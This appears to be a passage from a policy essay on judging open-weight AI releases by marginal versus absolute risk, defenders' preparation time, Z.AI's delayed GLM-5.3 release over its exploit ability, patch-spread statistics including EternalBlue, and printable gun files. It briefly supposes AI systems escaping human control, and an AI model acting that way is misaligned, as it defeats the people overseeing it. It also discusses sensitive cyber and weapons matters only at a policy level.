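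Some critics go further and argue that marginal risk cannot be small. Between three and ten companies build the most advanced models, so these critics reason that each must account for between a tenth and a third of the total risk. Even a tenth is far too much if the total risk includes human extinction.

A counterexample shows what is wrong with simply dividing the total. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to build one decides the outcome, and that AI has only a 10% chance of being safe.

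| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the 89.28% total. Dividing the total equally works reasonably well when the risks are small and independent, as with the two models that each had a 1% chance of escaping control. It fails when a catastrophe is likely anyway, and it can fail when developers use similar technology and so would tend to make the same mistakes.

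The counterexample corrects the critics' arithmetic but strengthens their case for cooperation. Each of the three developers could truthfully report that dropping out alone, without influencing the others, would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points. If all three dropped out, the risk would fall by the full 89.28 points. A small marginal risk is therefore compatible with a large total risk that the developers could avoid together.

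### Ways to keep the total in view

The simplest remedy for risk creep is to fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons compares a model's help with what people could do using only the best AI models of 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline. It estimates the probability of each part of an attack in that world from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, then calculates how much language models add.

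The Frontier Model Forum sees several problems with a fixed baseline. It could hold back careful companies while others went ahead, and companies might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so analysts comparing against 2023 could credit or blame AI for changes it did not cause. The first two problems concern who bears the burden of a strict standard, and do not make the measurement wrong. The third could make it misleading, but analysts could correct for known changes without moving the baseline with each new model.

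Companies could also report risk against both baselines. Alaga and Chen ask developers to at least make clear which one they use. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's new risk reports are meant to assess both overall and marginal risk. In the fifteen-release example, the tenth report would show that the model was 5% more dangerous than the previous one and 63% more dangerous than the starting level. Reporting this accumulated increase would not require anyone to act on it.

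A limit on the cumulative increase would force someone to act. If total danger could rise by no more than 20% above the starting level, three releases that each raised it by 5% would be allowed, and a fourth would break the limit. The fourth developer might complain, with some justice, that the first three had used up the allowance. Somebody would also have to measure the total, divide the allowance and enforce the limit, which no company can do for its competitors. Alaga and Chen make a less specific recommendation, that developers be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

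### When an equal model is already public

All these remedies work best before anyone publishes a dangerous model. Suppose an open-weight model has already crossed the threshold, thousands of people have copies, and a second developer must decide whether to publish an equally capable model. Under the absolute view, the developer should not publish. But as Tse and colleagues put it, a release that merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible adds minimal risk. This is a serious problem for the absolute view, which starts from concern for victims, because withholding the second model does nothing for them.

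Supposedly equal models are seldom equal in every way that matters to attackers. The second model might run on cheaper hardware, be easier to fine-tune, or be better at a part of the attack where the first is weak. Refusing to publish it would then prevent some harm. But this argument relies on marginal risk, so it can't show that absolute capability is the better test.

Refusing to publish a dangerous model after another developer has released one could also support a rule for the whole field. If the first dangerous release entitled everyone else to publish, developers who wanted to publish would only have to wait for the least careful developer to go first. A developer that refuses helps deny them that excuse. The effect depends on whether others are likely to follow, and a small developer with little influence may achieve almost nothing.

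The argument for refusing to release a model is much stronger if the existing equivalent is closed. Its developer can still repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to do so. If a second developer published equivalent weights because attackers could already jailbreak the closed model, it would make permanent a weakness that might have been fixed. This reason for refusal doesn't apply when the existing model is open, because its published weights can't be fixed or withdrawn in the same way.

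The absolute view is therefore more useful for judging the first open release past a threshold than the second. It still measures how much danger people face after the first release, but reducing that danger then depends mostly on better defences. Helen Toner also starts from a fixed capability, but she treats its first appearance in a frontier model as the point when defenders' time to prepare begins.

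## The case for judging a release by the time defenders have

If a dangerous capability will eventually reach everyone, withholding one model only changes when it arrives. The harm then depends largely on what defenders have done by that date. On this view, an open release should wait until defences against its worst uses are ready, or until more waiting would no longer give defenders useful time. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable in two years with the same abilities, whereas under a fixed capability threshold the decision would be the same in both years.

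### Why a fixed capability spreads

Toner made this argument in April 2025 in reply to people who think only strict limits on access can prevent catastrophic misuse of AI. She agrees that advanced models could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people will try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she does not think the answer is to keep such models out of circulation.

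She begins by arguing that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with computing worth at least $4.6 million, by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

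If costs always fell tenfold every two years, a capability that cost $100 million to develop would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. One company's claim about one model can't establish that rate, but with any steady fall, a high starting cost adds surprisingly little time. At the tenfold rate, a capability that first cost $1 billion would reach $100,000 only two years later than the $100 million one.

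Toner then distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the best models at any given time, so it moves as they improve. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few companies able to afford the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target stays at one level, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, because that help is just as dangerous after better models appear.

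Controls on a fixed capability become more invasive and less effective as the cost of reaching it falls. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, inspectors could watch a small number of enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but an AI task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that controls set at an absolute level of capability might one day have to cover individual citizens.

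Some supporters of open models conclude from this that governments should leave the models alone. Toner thinks that does nothing about the danger. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do but most attackers cannot do it yet.

### What defenders could do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues compare this work to adapting to climate change, which reduces the damage from warming, while cutting emissions reduces the warming itself. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep going through a cycle of three steps. People first identify a risk and work out how it could lead to harm. They then look for possible responses and compare their costs and side effects. Finally, they put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. Depending on the results, they may return to the first step.

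For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, and adding the newest models' capabilities to widely used defensive software before attackers get those capabilities. For biological attacks, she suggests developing drugs that work against many viruses and building the capacity to scale up vaccine production quickly. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

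Many of these measures don't involve AI, so they could be useful even if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Some people argue that only the frontier matters, because defenders can always use the best models against attackers who have older ones. Toner expects this to work in some cases, but treats it as one part of the preparation.

### Two ways to get more time

The first way to lengthen the buffer is to delay general availability. Toner supports limited efforts of this kind, including the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. For the same reason, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* recommends staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access.

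The second way is to start the buffer earlier, before any model has the capability, as long as defenders have a clear forecast of it. Toner thought the world had already reached this point for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

Suppose a closed model shows a new hacking skill in January, an open model with the same skill is due in July, and defenders need twelve months to build and install protection. Attackers who have the open model do $2 million of harm a month until the defenders finish, and none after that.

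| What happens | Months of exposure after the open release | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders start in January | 6 | $12 million |
| Defenders start in January and the open release comes two months late | 4 | $8 million |
| A forecast lets defenders start three months earlier | 3 | $6 million |
| Both the delay and the earlier start | 1 | $2 million |
| Defenders do nothing until the open release | 12 | $24 million |

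In the last case, delaying the release would only postpone the same $24 million of harm, because defenders would start later too. A delay also achieves nothing if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. An earlier forecast is useful even if some developers don't hold back.

### The dispute with non-proliferation

Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which calls for governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors" much as they guard nuclear material. The strategy relies on three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from diverting them. Developers would protect the weights of their most capable models from theft and leaks. Public-facing services would refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need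 sensitive capabilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues base this on who benefits when a technology spreads. They would share a technology widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. In their view, biology and critical infrastructure both favour attackers. An engineered virus copies itself while scientists look for a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Infrastructure operators may leave software unpatched for years because the system has to run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient.

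They therefore suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think such a release could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing the weights, because terrorists could also get them and are much more likely to use them to make biological weapons.

Toner's point about cost is a serious problem for the chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that computing power is the main source of AI capability, citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This supports using chips to track who can build the best models, but it doesn't show that a government could keep a given level of capability scarce, because the computing power needed to reach it keeps falling. Toner thinks export controls could limit the number of world-class clusters but are useless for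 stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

The two sides are closer on timing than Toner suggests when she describes Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. In the expert version of their paper, they call non-proliferation "not a permanent solution" and value it because it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. They give stronger infrastructure and stockpiles of protective equipment as examples, both of which are also on Toner's list. She suspects that many other supporters of non-proliferation really want a delay of a year or two.

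It is harder to agree on what to do if the defences are still not ready when the time runs out. The proposed ban on publishing virologist models has no end date, which makes sense if a good defence may never arrive. Toner would put the effort into preparation, because she expects long-term denial to fail even where it is most needed. A ban could still be worth having while few people can afford to train such a model themselves, which is consistent with her support for limited delays.

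Her argument covers only deliberate misuse. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

The UK's AI Security Institute already treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, whereas NTIA valued it largely as time to decide on restrictions. In August 2026, a developer of open models deliberately lengthened that lag.

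On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company would use the time to test and strengthen the safety controls, and would give selected security partners access in controlled environments. It promised the weights "soon in two weeks", as quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Customers could use the model through Z.AI's own service from the start.

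Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting real flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws but had not aimed for so large a gain in exploiting them.

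Z.AI published the model as promised, on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports that the release followed about two weeks of safety testing and hardening. By 2 September, users had downloaded the main version more than 94,000 times, and other developers had published compressed versions that run on less powerful hardware. The model card gives no safety test results, so outsiders cannot tell from it what the delay achieved.

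Strengthening the model's own safeguards could do little lasting good once the weights were public. Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model. Fixes to the software that attackers might target last longer. Z.AI and Chinese security teams used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SemiAnalysis, and Z.AI offered to scan other open-source projects. But two weeks is very little time to write patches and get users to install them.

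Z.AI had also announced the delay as a set period of about two weeks, rather than one lasting until defenders were ready. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced, alongside investment in society's preparedness. This stricter test is closer to the logic of the adaptation buffer than a set period is. However, if the evidence never arrives, the test becomes an indefinite ban. A less careful developer can also end everyone's preparation time by publishing first.

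### What has to be true for the time to help

Defenders first need enough warning. Bernardi and colleagues propose gathering it from reports of large training runs, tests before release, and records of incidents afterwards. In 2024 they noted that a frontier model had been released without any public body testing it first. The lag between closed and open models, and so the warning defenders get, also varies by skill. In Z.AI's comparison, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the leading closed models at finding known flaws but was more than 20 points behind the best of them on ExploitBench. Defenders who assumed the same lag for all hacking skills could therefore prepare for the wrong attack first.

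They also have to act on the warning. Public agencies sometimes do. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for example, invested in protecting infrastructure because they anticipated AI tools that find software flaws. But societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues expect trouble wherever the people who understand a risk cannot convince others, institutions lack the money or skill to respond, or countries fail to coordinate. Toner worries that reforming the security of critical infrastructure may prove too difficult in the time available. If AI advances very fast, governments might also have to handle several new threats at once, during an economic or political crisis, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that case.

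Finally, there must be a defence that defenders can put in place before attackers get the capability. Sometimes it has to be invented first, as airbags were. If scientists cannot develop a treatment in time, a longer buffer may still let governments stockpile masks or improve outbreak detection, but these measures limit the damage without removing the threat. Software flaws are a more favourable case because patches can remove them completely.

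## How fast published exploits lose value as patches spread

A patch removes a software flaw completely, but a published exploit still works on systems that haven't been patched. Owners fix half of the vulnerable systems within weeks on some targets but take about a year on others. Nearly everywhere, a minority of systems stays open to attack for much longer than this half-life suggests. In the best-known case, EternalBlue, attackers did the most damage after the patch had come out.

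### Secret exploits can last for years

An exploit can keep its full value for as long as the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the maker has not discovered or not yet fixed. In 2017 the US research organisation RAND published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (lead author Ablon), a study of 207 zero-day exploits from a private group's collection, covering 2002 to 2016. The study treats the group as a stand-in for a government with its own hackers.

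According to RAND's announcement, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), the flaws in the study stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. If secret flaws became public at a constant rate, that average would mean a half-life of about 4.8 years (6.9 × ln 2).

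Turning a flaw into a working exploit took much less time, a median of 22 days. In a typical year, outsiders independently discovered and disclosed only 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

These numbers help in estimating how much of a leak's harm was avoidable. If there is only about a one in eighteen chance that someone else would have disclosed the flaw within a year, a person who leaks a secret exploit can hardly claim that it was about to come out anyway. Someone who holds the lead view should therefore regard such a leak as very harmful.

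The collection came from a single group, and Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. The rediscovery rate also includes only discoveries that became public, so it leaves out any case where a rival agency found the same flaw and kept quiet.

### Publication starts the repairs

Once a flaw is public, the software's maker has a strong reason to fix it. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the maker first and publish only when a patch is ready, which is called coordinated disclosure. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues found in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) that patching began within a week before or after disclosure for 77% of the flaws they studied. Makers were therefore usually prompt, and most of the delay came afterwards, while the patch spread.

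Attackers also start early. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* examined 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers later exploited. For over 80% of them, the patch came out at about the same time as the flaw's entry in the main public catalogue, but more than half of them already had exploit code by then.

### Measuring how patches spread

Researchers measure the spread of a patch with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here a vulnerable system "dies" when its owner fixes it. The survival function S(t) is the share of systems still vulnerable after time t. It starts at 1, and the half-life is the time at which it reaches 0.5.

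The method is useful because researchers lose track of many computers before their owners patch them. For example, a study might start with 100 vulnerable computers. Owners patch 20 in the first month, so S falls to 0.8. Another 20 then drop out of the study, perhaps because their owners removed the software that reported the data. In the second month, owners patch 15 of the remaining 60, which leaves 75% of that group vulnerable. The estimate is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60% still vulnerable. Counting the missing computers as unpatched would give 65%, and excluding them from the start would give about 56%.

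Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* recommends the half-life over the more familiar average time to patch, because the half-life takes account of flaws that nobody has fixed. The average can be misleading if analysts count only completed repairs, since a company can then improve its figure by fixing easy flaws quickly and leaving the hard ones open indefinitely.

### What happened on 8.4 million computers

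Nappa and colleagues used data from Symantec's security software to follow patching on 8.4 million computers over five years, ending in 2012. They studied 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs. Patches typically took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. They reached half of security analysts' computers in 18 days and half of software developers' in 24.

The differences between programs were much larger. The table gives median times for five of the ten.

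| Program | Days until half of computers had the patch | Days until 90% had it | Share of updates that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |

The times to reach 90% include only updates that did so during the study. This makes Firefox appear faster than Chrome, although most Firefox updates never reached 90%.

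Chrome did best because every version updated itself. But even Chrome took about eight months to update 90% of its copies, whereas earlier research had found 97% of active copies updated within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute the gap to their own count, which included copies that people had installed but rarely opened. A computer can also hold several copies of the same flawed code. For example, printer software may install an old version of Adobe Reader so that the owner can read the manual. Owners who update their main copy then believe they are safe, but attackers can sometimes still reach the forgotten one.

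Exploits usually appeared before most computers were patched. For 54 flaws with a recorded exploit, researchers estimated the share of computers already patched when the exploit appeared, and the median was at most 14%. For all but one of the exploits that Symantec detected in real attacks, more than half of the computers were still vulnerable when the exploit appeared.

The data are old, and several of the programs began updating silently during the study, so this kind of software is probably patched faster now. The contrast between automatic and manual updating has probably held up better than the exact numbers.

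### Half-lives in companies

Cyentia Institute's *Patching, Fast and Slow* summarises several years of data on how companies fix flaws in servers, routers and other equipment as well as desktop programs. It gives a half-life of 36 days for flaws in Microsoft systems and 369 days for flaws in network devices, such as routers and firewalls.

The Cyentia Institute attributes much of the difference to the work a patch requires. New versions of Windows can usually install updates automatically. Other equipment needs somebody to test the patch, judge the risk of installing it and make the change by hand. Support from the maker also matters, since flaws persisted for a long time on versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

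Companies repaired flaws with the lowest severity scores fastest, and flaws with the maximum score were among the slowest to be repaired. But companies, especially large ones, gave priority to flaws with known exploits. Publishing an exploit may therefore speed up repairs even when the patch has been available for some time.

The Cyentia Institute puts the half-life across all systems at about a month. Empirical Security reports an overall half-life of 159 days, based on an earlier volume of the same research series that covered more than 500 companies and 3 billion findings. Neither source explains the difference. The Cyentia figure covers "active assets", so it may leave out neglected machines that the older figure included. The mix of equipment could also have changed.

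The mix of flaws alone can greatly change the overall half-life. Suppose that some flaws have Microsoft's half-life of 36 days and the rest have the network devices' 369 days. The combined half-life is about 41 days if 90% of the flaws are the Microsoft kind, about 94 days if half are, and 159 days if 35% are. One overall half-life is therefore a poor guide to any particular exploit, though this example doesn't prove that the mix caused the gap.

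### The long tail

Even a half-life for the right kind of system can badly understate how many flaws remain unpatched later. If flaws on Microsoft systems had a constant half-life of 36 days, the share remaining after a year would be (1/2)^(365/36), or 0.09%. The Cyentia Institute reports that about 15% of flaws on Microsoft and Mac systems remain after a year, more than 150 times that share.

Patching slows because the most careful owners patch first, leaving mostly systems whose owners can't or won't patch them. A simple model reproduces both reported figures by assuming that owners patch 85% of systems with a half-life of 28 days and never patch the other 15%.

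| Days after patching starts | Still vulnerable with a constant 36-day half-life | Still vulnerable in the two-group model |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 50% | 50% |
| 72 | 25% | 29% |
| 180 | 3% | 16% |
| 365 | 0.09% | 15% |

The columns are close for the first two months, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early measurements. But if an exploit initially does $1 million of harm a month and attackers keep choosing targets at random, the total harm is about $1.7 million with the constant half-life and about $10 million over five years in the two-group model. The 15% of systems that nobody patches account for $9 million of that $10 million.

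In practice, owners eventually patch or replace some of those systems, and attackers may lose interest, so the total would probably be lower. But attackers who search for vulnerable systems instead of choosing at random could do more damage. In either case, halving the fast group's half-life would save only about $0.6 million, while getting rid of the neglected systems would save $9 million.

Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, found a similar pattern across the internet. He used 30 months of data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to count systems with flaws that attackers were known to have used. For most flaws, the number fell slowly and tended to level out. Sharp drops always came from owners retiring old equipment, not from faster patching. One such drop occurred among Microsoft Exchange email servers in the spring of 2023, around the time Microsoft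 ended support for the 2013 version.

Shodan recognises only some flaws and sometimes misidentifies systems, so Kopriva's counts are approximate. He also notes exceptions, including a 2019 flaw that owners patched quickly, leaving almost no systems vulnerable.

### EternalBlue

Microsoft released the patch against EternalBlue on 14 March 2017, according to SC Magazine's *Attempted cyberattacks using EternalBlue exploit soar in recent months*. The Shadow Brokers leaked the tool in April. The leak still did significant harm, so the release of a patch is not enough to make an exploit worthless.

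In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry around the world. The program locked victims' files and demanded a ransom. Each infected computer searched the internet for other vulnerable machines and copied the program to them.

NotPetya followed in late June, more than three months after the patch. It also demanded a ransom, but Threatpost, which calls it ExPetr, reported that the demand was a disguise. The program left computers unusable, and its creators never meant to restore the data.

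Ordinary patching would not have been fast enough to prevent this. With the 36-day half-life for Microsoft systems, about a third of vulnerable computers would still have lacked the patch when WannaCry spread, and about 13% when NotPetya did. The second figure would be higher because some computers are patched much later than a constant half-life predicts.

Programs that copy themselves also make the last few unpatched computers much more dangerous. Threatpost noted that one vulnerable computer was enough for either attack to succeed on a network. If each computer has a 1% chance of lacking the patch, a company with 100 computers has a 63% chance of having at least one unpatched computer (1 − 0.99^100). The company's risk therefore falls much more slowly than the share of unpatched computers.

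In the earlier expression for harmful value, p was already falling when the Shadow Brokers published the tool, but the leak raised N because anyone could now use it. Packaging the tool in a self-spreading program probably raised D as well, since one successful attack could affect many victims. These increases outweighed the early effect of the patch.

Many owners had still not installed the fix after both attacks. Dark Reading's *50,000 Machines Remain Vulnerable to EternalBlue Attacks* reported that a free scanning tool had found about 50,000 vulnerable machines by 12 July 2017. The tool's creator believed the real number was much higher, since people had used it to check only about 8 million internet addresses.

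Attackers kept trying to use EternalBlue for years after the patch. In May 2019, two years after the patch, the security company ESET was blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts a day, close to the highest level on record, according to its news site WeLiveSecurity (2019). Nearly a million machines were exposing the obsolete Windows file-sharing system that EternalBlue attacked. Some of these machines may have had the patch, and a blocked attempt does no harm, so neither number measures successful attacks. In early 2020, attacks on the same flaw were still the top network threat that the security company McAfee detected, according to Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem*.

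In the most recent count, from July 2022, *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) found 5,565 vulnerable machines directly reachable from the internet. Some of the detections may have been wrong, but even if half were, thousands of vulnerable machines would remain. The count excludes vulnerable machines inside company networks, which attackers can reach after breaking in some other way.

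The counts from 2017 and 2022 used different methods, so they cannot give a reliable half-life. But EternalBlue clearly lost most of its targets. This took years, even though the flaw had been in the news worldwide and had a free patch from the start.

### How soon attackers strike

The average time between a flaw's patch and the first attack using that flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google estimates −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch came out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, concludes that attacks now routinely begin before a patch is available.

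The average can be −7 days even if attackers use most flaws after the patch. For example, it would be −7 if they used nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute found evidence of attacks on only 473 of more than 18,000 flaws catalogued in 2019. For three-quarters of those 473, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected an attack.

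The negative average also reflects attacks that used secret exploits before a patch existed. Published exploits are used mostly after the patch is released. In 2025, for example, at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before Microsoft released patches, and three more began attacking it afterwards.

The date of the first attack is a poor guide to when most attacks happen. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute found that defenders usually needed about a month after a patch to fix half of their vulnerable systems, while attackers needed about two and a half months to reach half their peak number of target organisations.

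Harmful value can therefore rise after the patch comes out. Suppose the number of attackers starts at 10% of its eventual peak, when every system is vulnerable, and reaches 50% after two and a half months, when 29% of systems are still vulnerable, as in the two-group model. Harmful value rises by 45%, from 10% (10% × 100%) to 14.5% (50% × 29%), even though the chance of finding a vulnerable system has fallen by more than two-thirds.

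Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute judged that attackers had the advantage for about nine of the fifteen months they studied, and for twelve months when an exploit came out before the patch. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix, so it benefits from concern about slow patching, but Cyentia did the analysis.

Other defences can help before owners install the patch. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) recorded attack traffic aimed at 63 newly published flaws over two years and compared its timing with the release of detection rules, which let a company's network equipment recognise and block a particular attack. Judged by the order of events for each flaw, defenders succeeded only 56% of the time. But the rules could have stopped 95% of the attack traffic, because most of it came after they were available.

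This assumes that companies install new rules automatically. Where they do, a published exploit can lose much of its value before its target has a patch. Pauley and colleagues still advise automatic patching of critical software, because some attacks come very soon after an announcement.

### Repairs in 2025

The newest figures on patching suggest that defenders fell behind in 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the telecommunications company Verizon's annual data breach report, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon looked at flaws that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists as "known exploited". Owners have the strongest reason to fix these flaws because attackers have definitely used them.

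Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), exploited flaws became the most common way into a victim's network over the same period, for the first time in the report's 19-year history, accounting for 31% of breaches. Mandiant's figure for the intrusions it investigated in 2025 was 32%.

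Verizon blames the slower repairs on a large increase in the number of flaws. Its data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so that surge cannot explain the change. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, a security company that supplied some of the data, also reports that companies were fixing more flaws than ever, but the number they had to fix grew faster. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected systems were still vulnerable, compared with 27% a year earlier. Qualys sells products for this problem, but Verizon also found that repairs had slowed.

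runZero's *Beyond bugs* quotes Verizon's suggestion that there may be a practical limit to patching speed, since even the best organisations fix only 30–40% of known exploited flaws in the first week after detection. A limit in one year's data might reflect current working methods more than anything permanent. Automatic updates already do better on some software.

Other measurements give very different times. For 2023, Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* reported a median of 174 days for flaws on CISA's list and 621 days for other flaws, using data from the security ratings company Bitsight. Abbasi gives a median of nine days between detection and repair, but that figure probably leaves out unrepaired systems, which would make it look much better than Verizon's. The figures cannot be combined into a single trend, and comparisons within one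 source are safer.

### Which exploits expire

How long a published exploit stays useful depends more on its target than on the exploit itself.

| Target | Evidence | Likely course of a published exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that update themselves | Half of computers had Chrome's patches in 15 days | Loses most of its targets within weeks, except for forgotten copies |
| Supported Windows and Mac computers | Half-life of 36 days for Microsoft; about 15% of flaws left after a year on either system | Falls quickly at first, then levels out |
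| Routers, firewalls and other network devices | Half-life of 369 days | Keeps about half of its targets for a year |
| Products without support from their makers | Very slow repairs on old versions of Windows | Lasts until owners replace the product |

RAND calls flaws in the last group "immortal" if the maker will never issue another update. Owners have no patch to install, so an exploit for one of these flaws can keep working as a gun file does, rather than losing value like an exploit for a web browser. Owners can still disconnect or replace the equipment, but that costs far more than an update.

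Attackers are also paying more attention to targets that owners repair slowly. Kutscher reports that spies deliberately attack routers and other network devices, which usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. The security company Eclypsium noted that network devices rose from 1.5% to 5% of breaches in Verizon's data in a year. Part of that increase came from a change in how Verizon classifies cases. Patching a device may not end the harm, since some intruders remain inside after the standard repairs.

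Extra time helps defenders more on some systems than on others. Even if every patch had been ready on the first day, Z.AI's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would have given owners time to fix about a quarter of vulnerable Microsoft systems and less than 3% of network devices. In seven months, the upper end of AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, owners would fix most of the Microsoft systems, but about two-thirds of the network devices would still be vulnerable.

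## Gun files and pathogen sequences, which no patch reaches

A patch protects a computer by changing it, but nobody can make the human body bulletproof. A printable gun file therefore has no equivalent of a patch half-life. It keeps working as long as people can get a printer, printing material, ammunition and any other parts the design needs. Vaccines can protect some people from a dangerous virus, but its published genetic sequence can become more useful to attackers as the other things they need get cheaper.

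### Better designs displace older ones

The Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, was the first printable gun design to spread widely online. The US organisation Defense Distributed published it in May 2013. The State Department ordered the files taken down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies are still online.

In *Printing Insecurity*, Walther (2014) judged existing arms controls adequate for such guns but thought that progress in printing needed watching. The designs have since improved. The FGC-9, a "hybrid" gun that appeared in 2020, combines printed parts with unregulated metal ones and is far more reliable than the Liberator.

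*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) collected 186 cases from police, press and online reports between 2014 and August 2023. Fully printed guns such as the Liberator appeared in 14 of them. Hybrid guns appeared in 64, of which 46 involved the FGC-9. Other designs have partly displaced the Liberator, but anyone who prints one today gets the same crude pistol as in 2013.

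The most common type, found in 87 cases, combined a printed frame with factory-made parts. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* links this to US law, which requires a serial number only on the frame or receiver, the part that holds the others together. Many European countries also control parts such as the barrel, and hybrid guns are more common there. A gun file's usefulness therefore depends partly on how the law treats the unprinted parts.

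### Recoveries are rising

Schaufelbühl and colleagues found fewer than ten cases a year until 2020, then a sharp rise from 2021. They suggest that better designs and instructions drew in more people, and that online communities made it easier to share files and advice. But police also began to publicise such cases more often, so the rise in reports probably exaggerates the rise in guns.

Later police figures show the same trend. Twenty US cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, equivalent to doubling about every fourteen months, according to a study by the gun-control group Everytown, reported by WUFT (2025). The study followed the same cities throughout, so the increase can't come from adding cities, although police may have become better at recognising printed guns. New Zealand police seized two printed guns in 2022 and 87 in 2025, according to the Otago Daily Times'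 *'Definite increase'*. Those 87 were only about 1.3% of the 6,760 firearms seized that year.

Controls on physical parts have worked better than the order against the Liberator. Everytown (2025) reports that recoveries of guns made with parts from the company Polymer80 fell 43% between 2022 and 2024, after lawsuits and new regulation.

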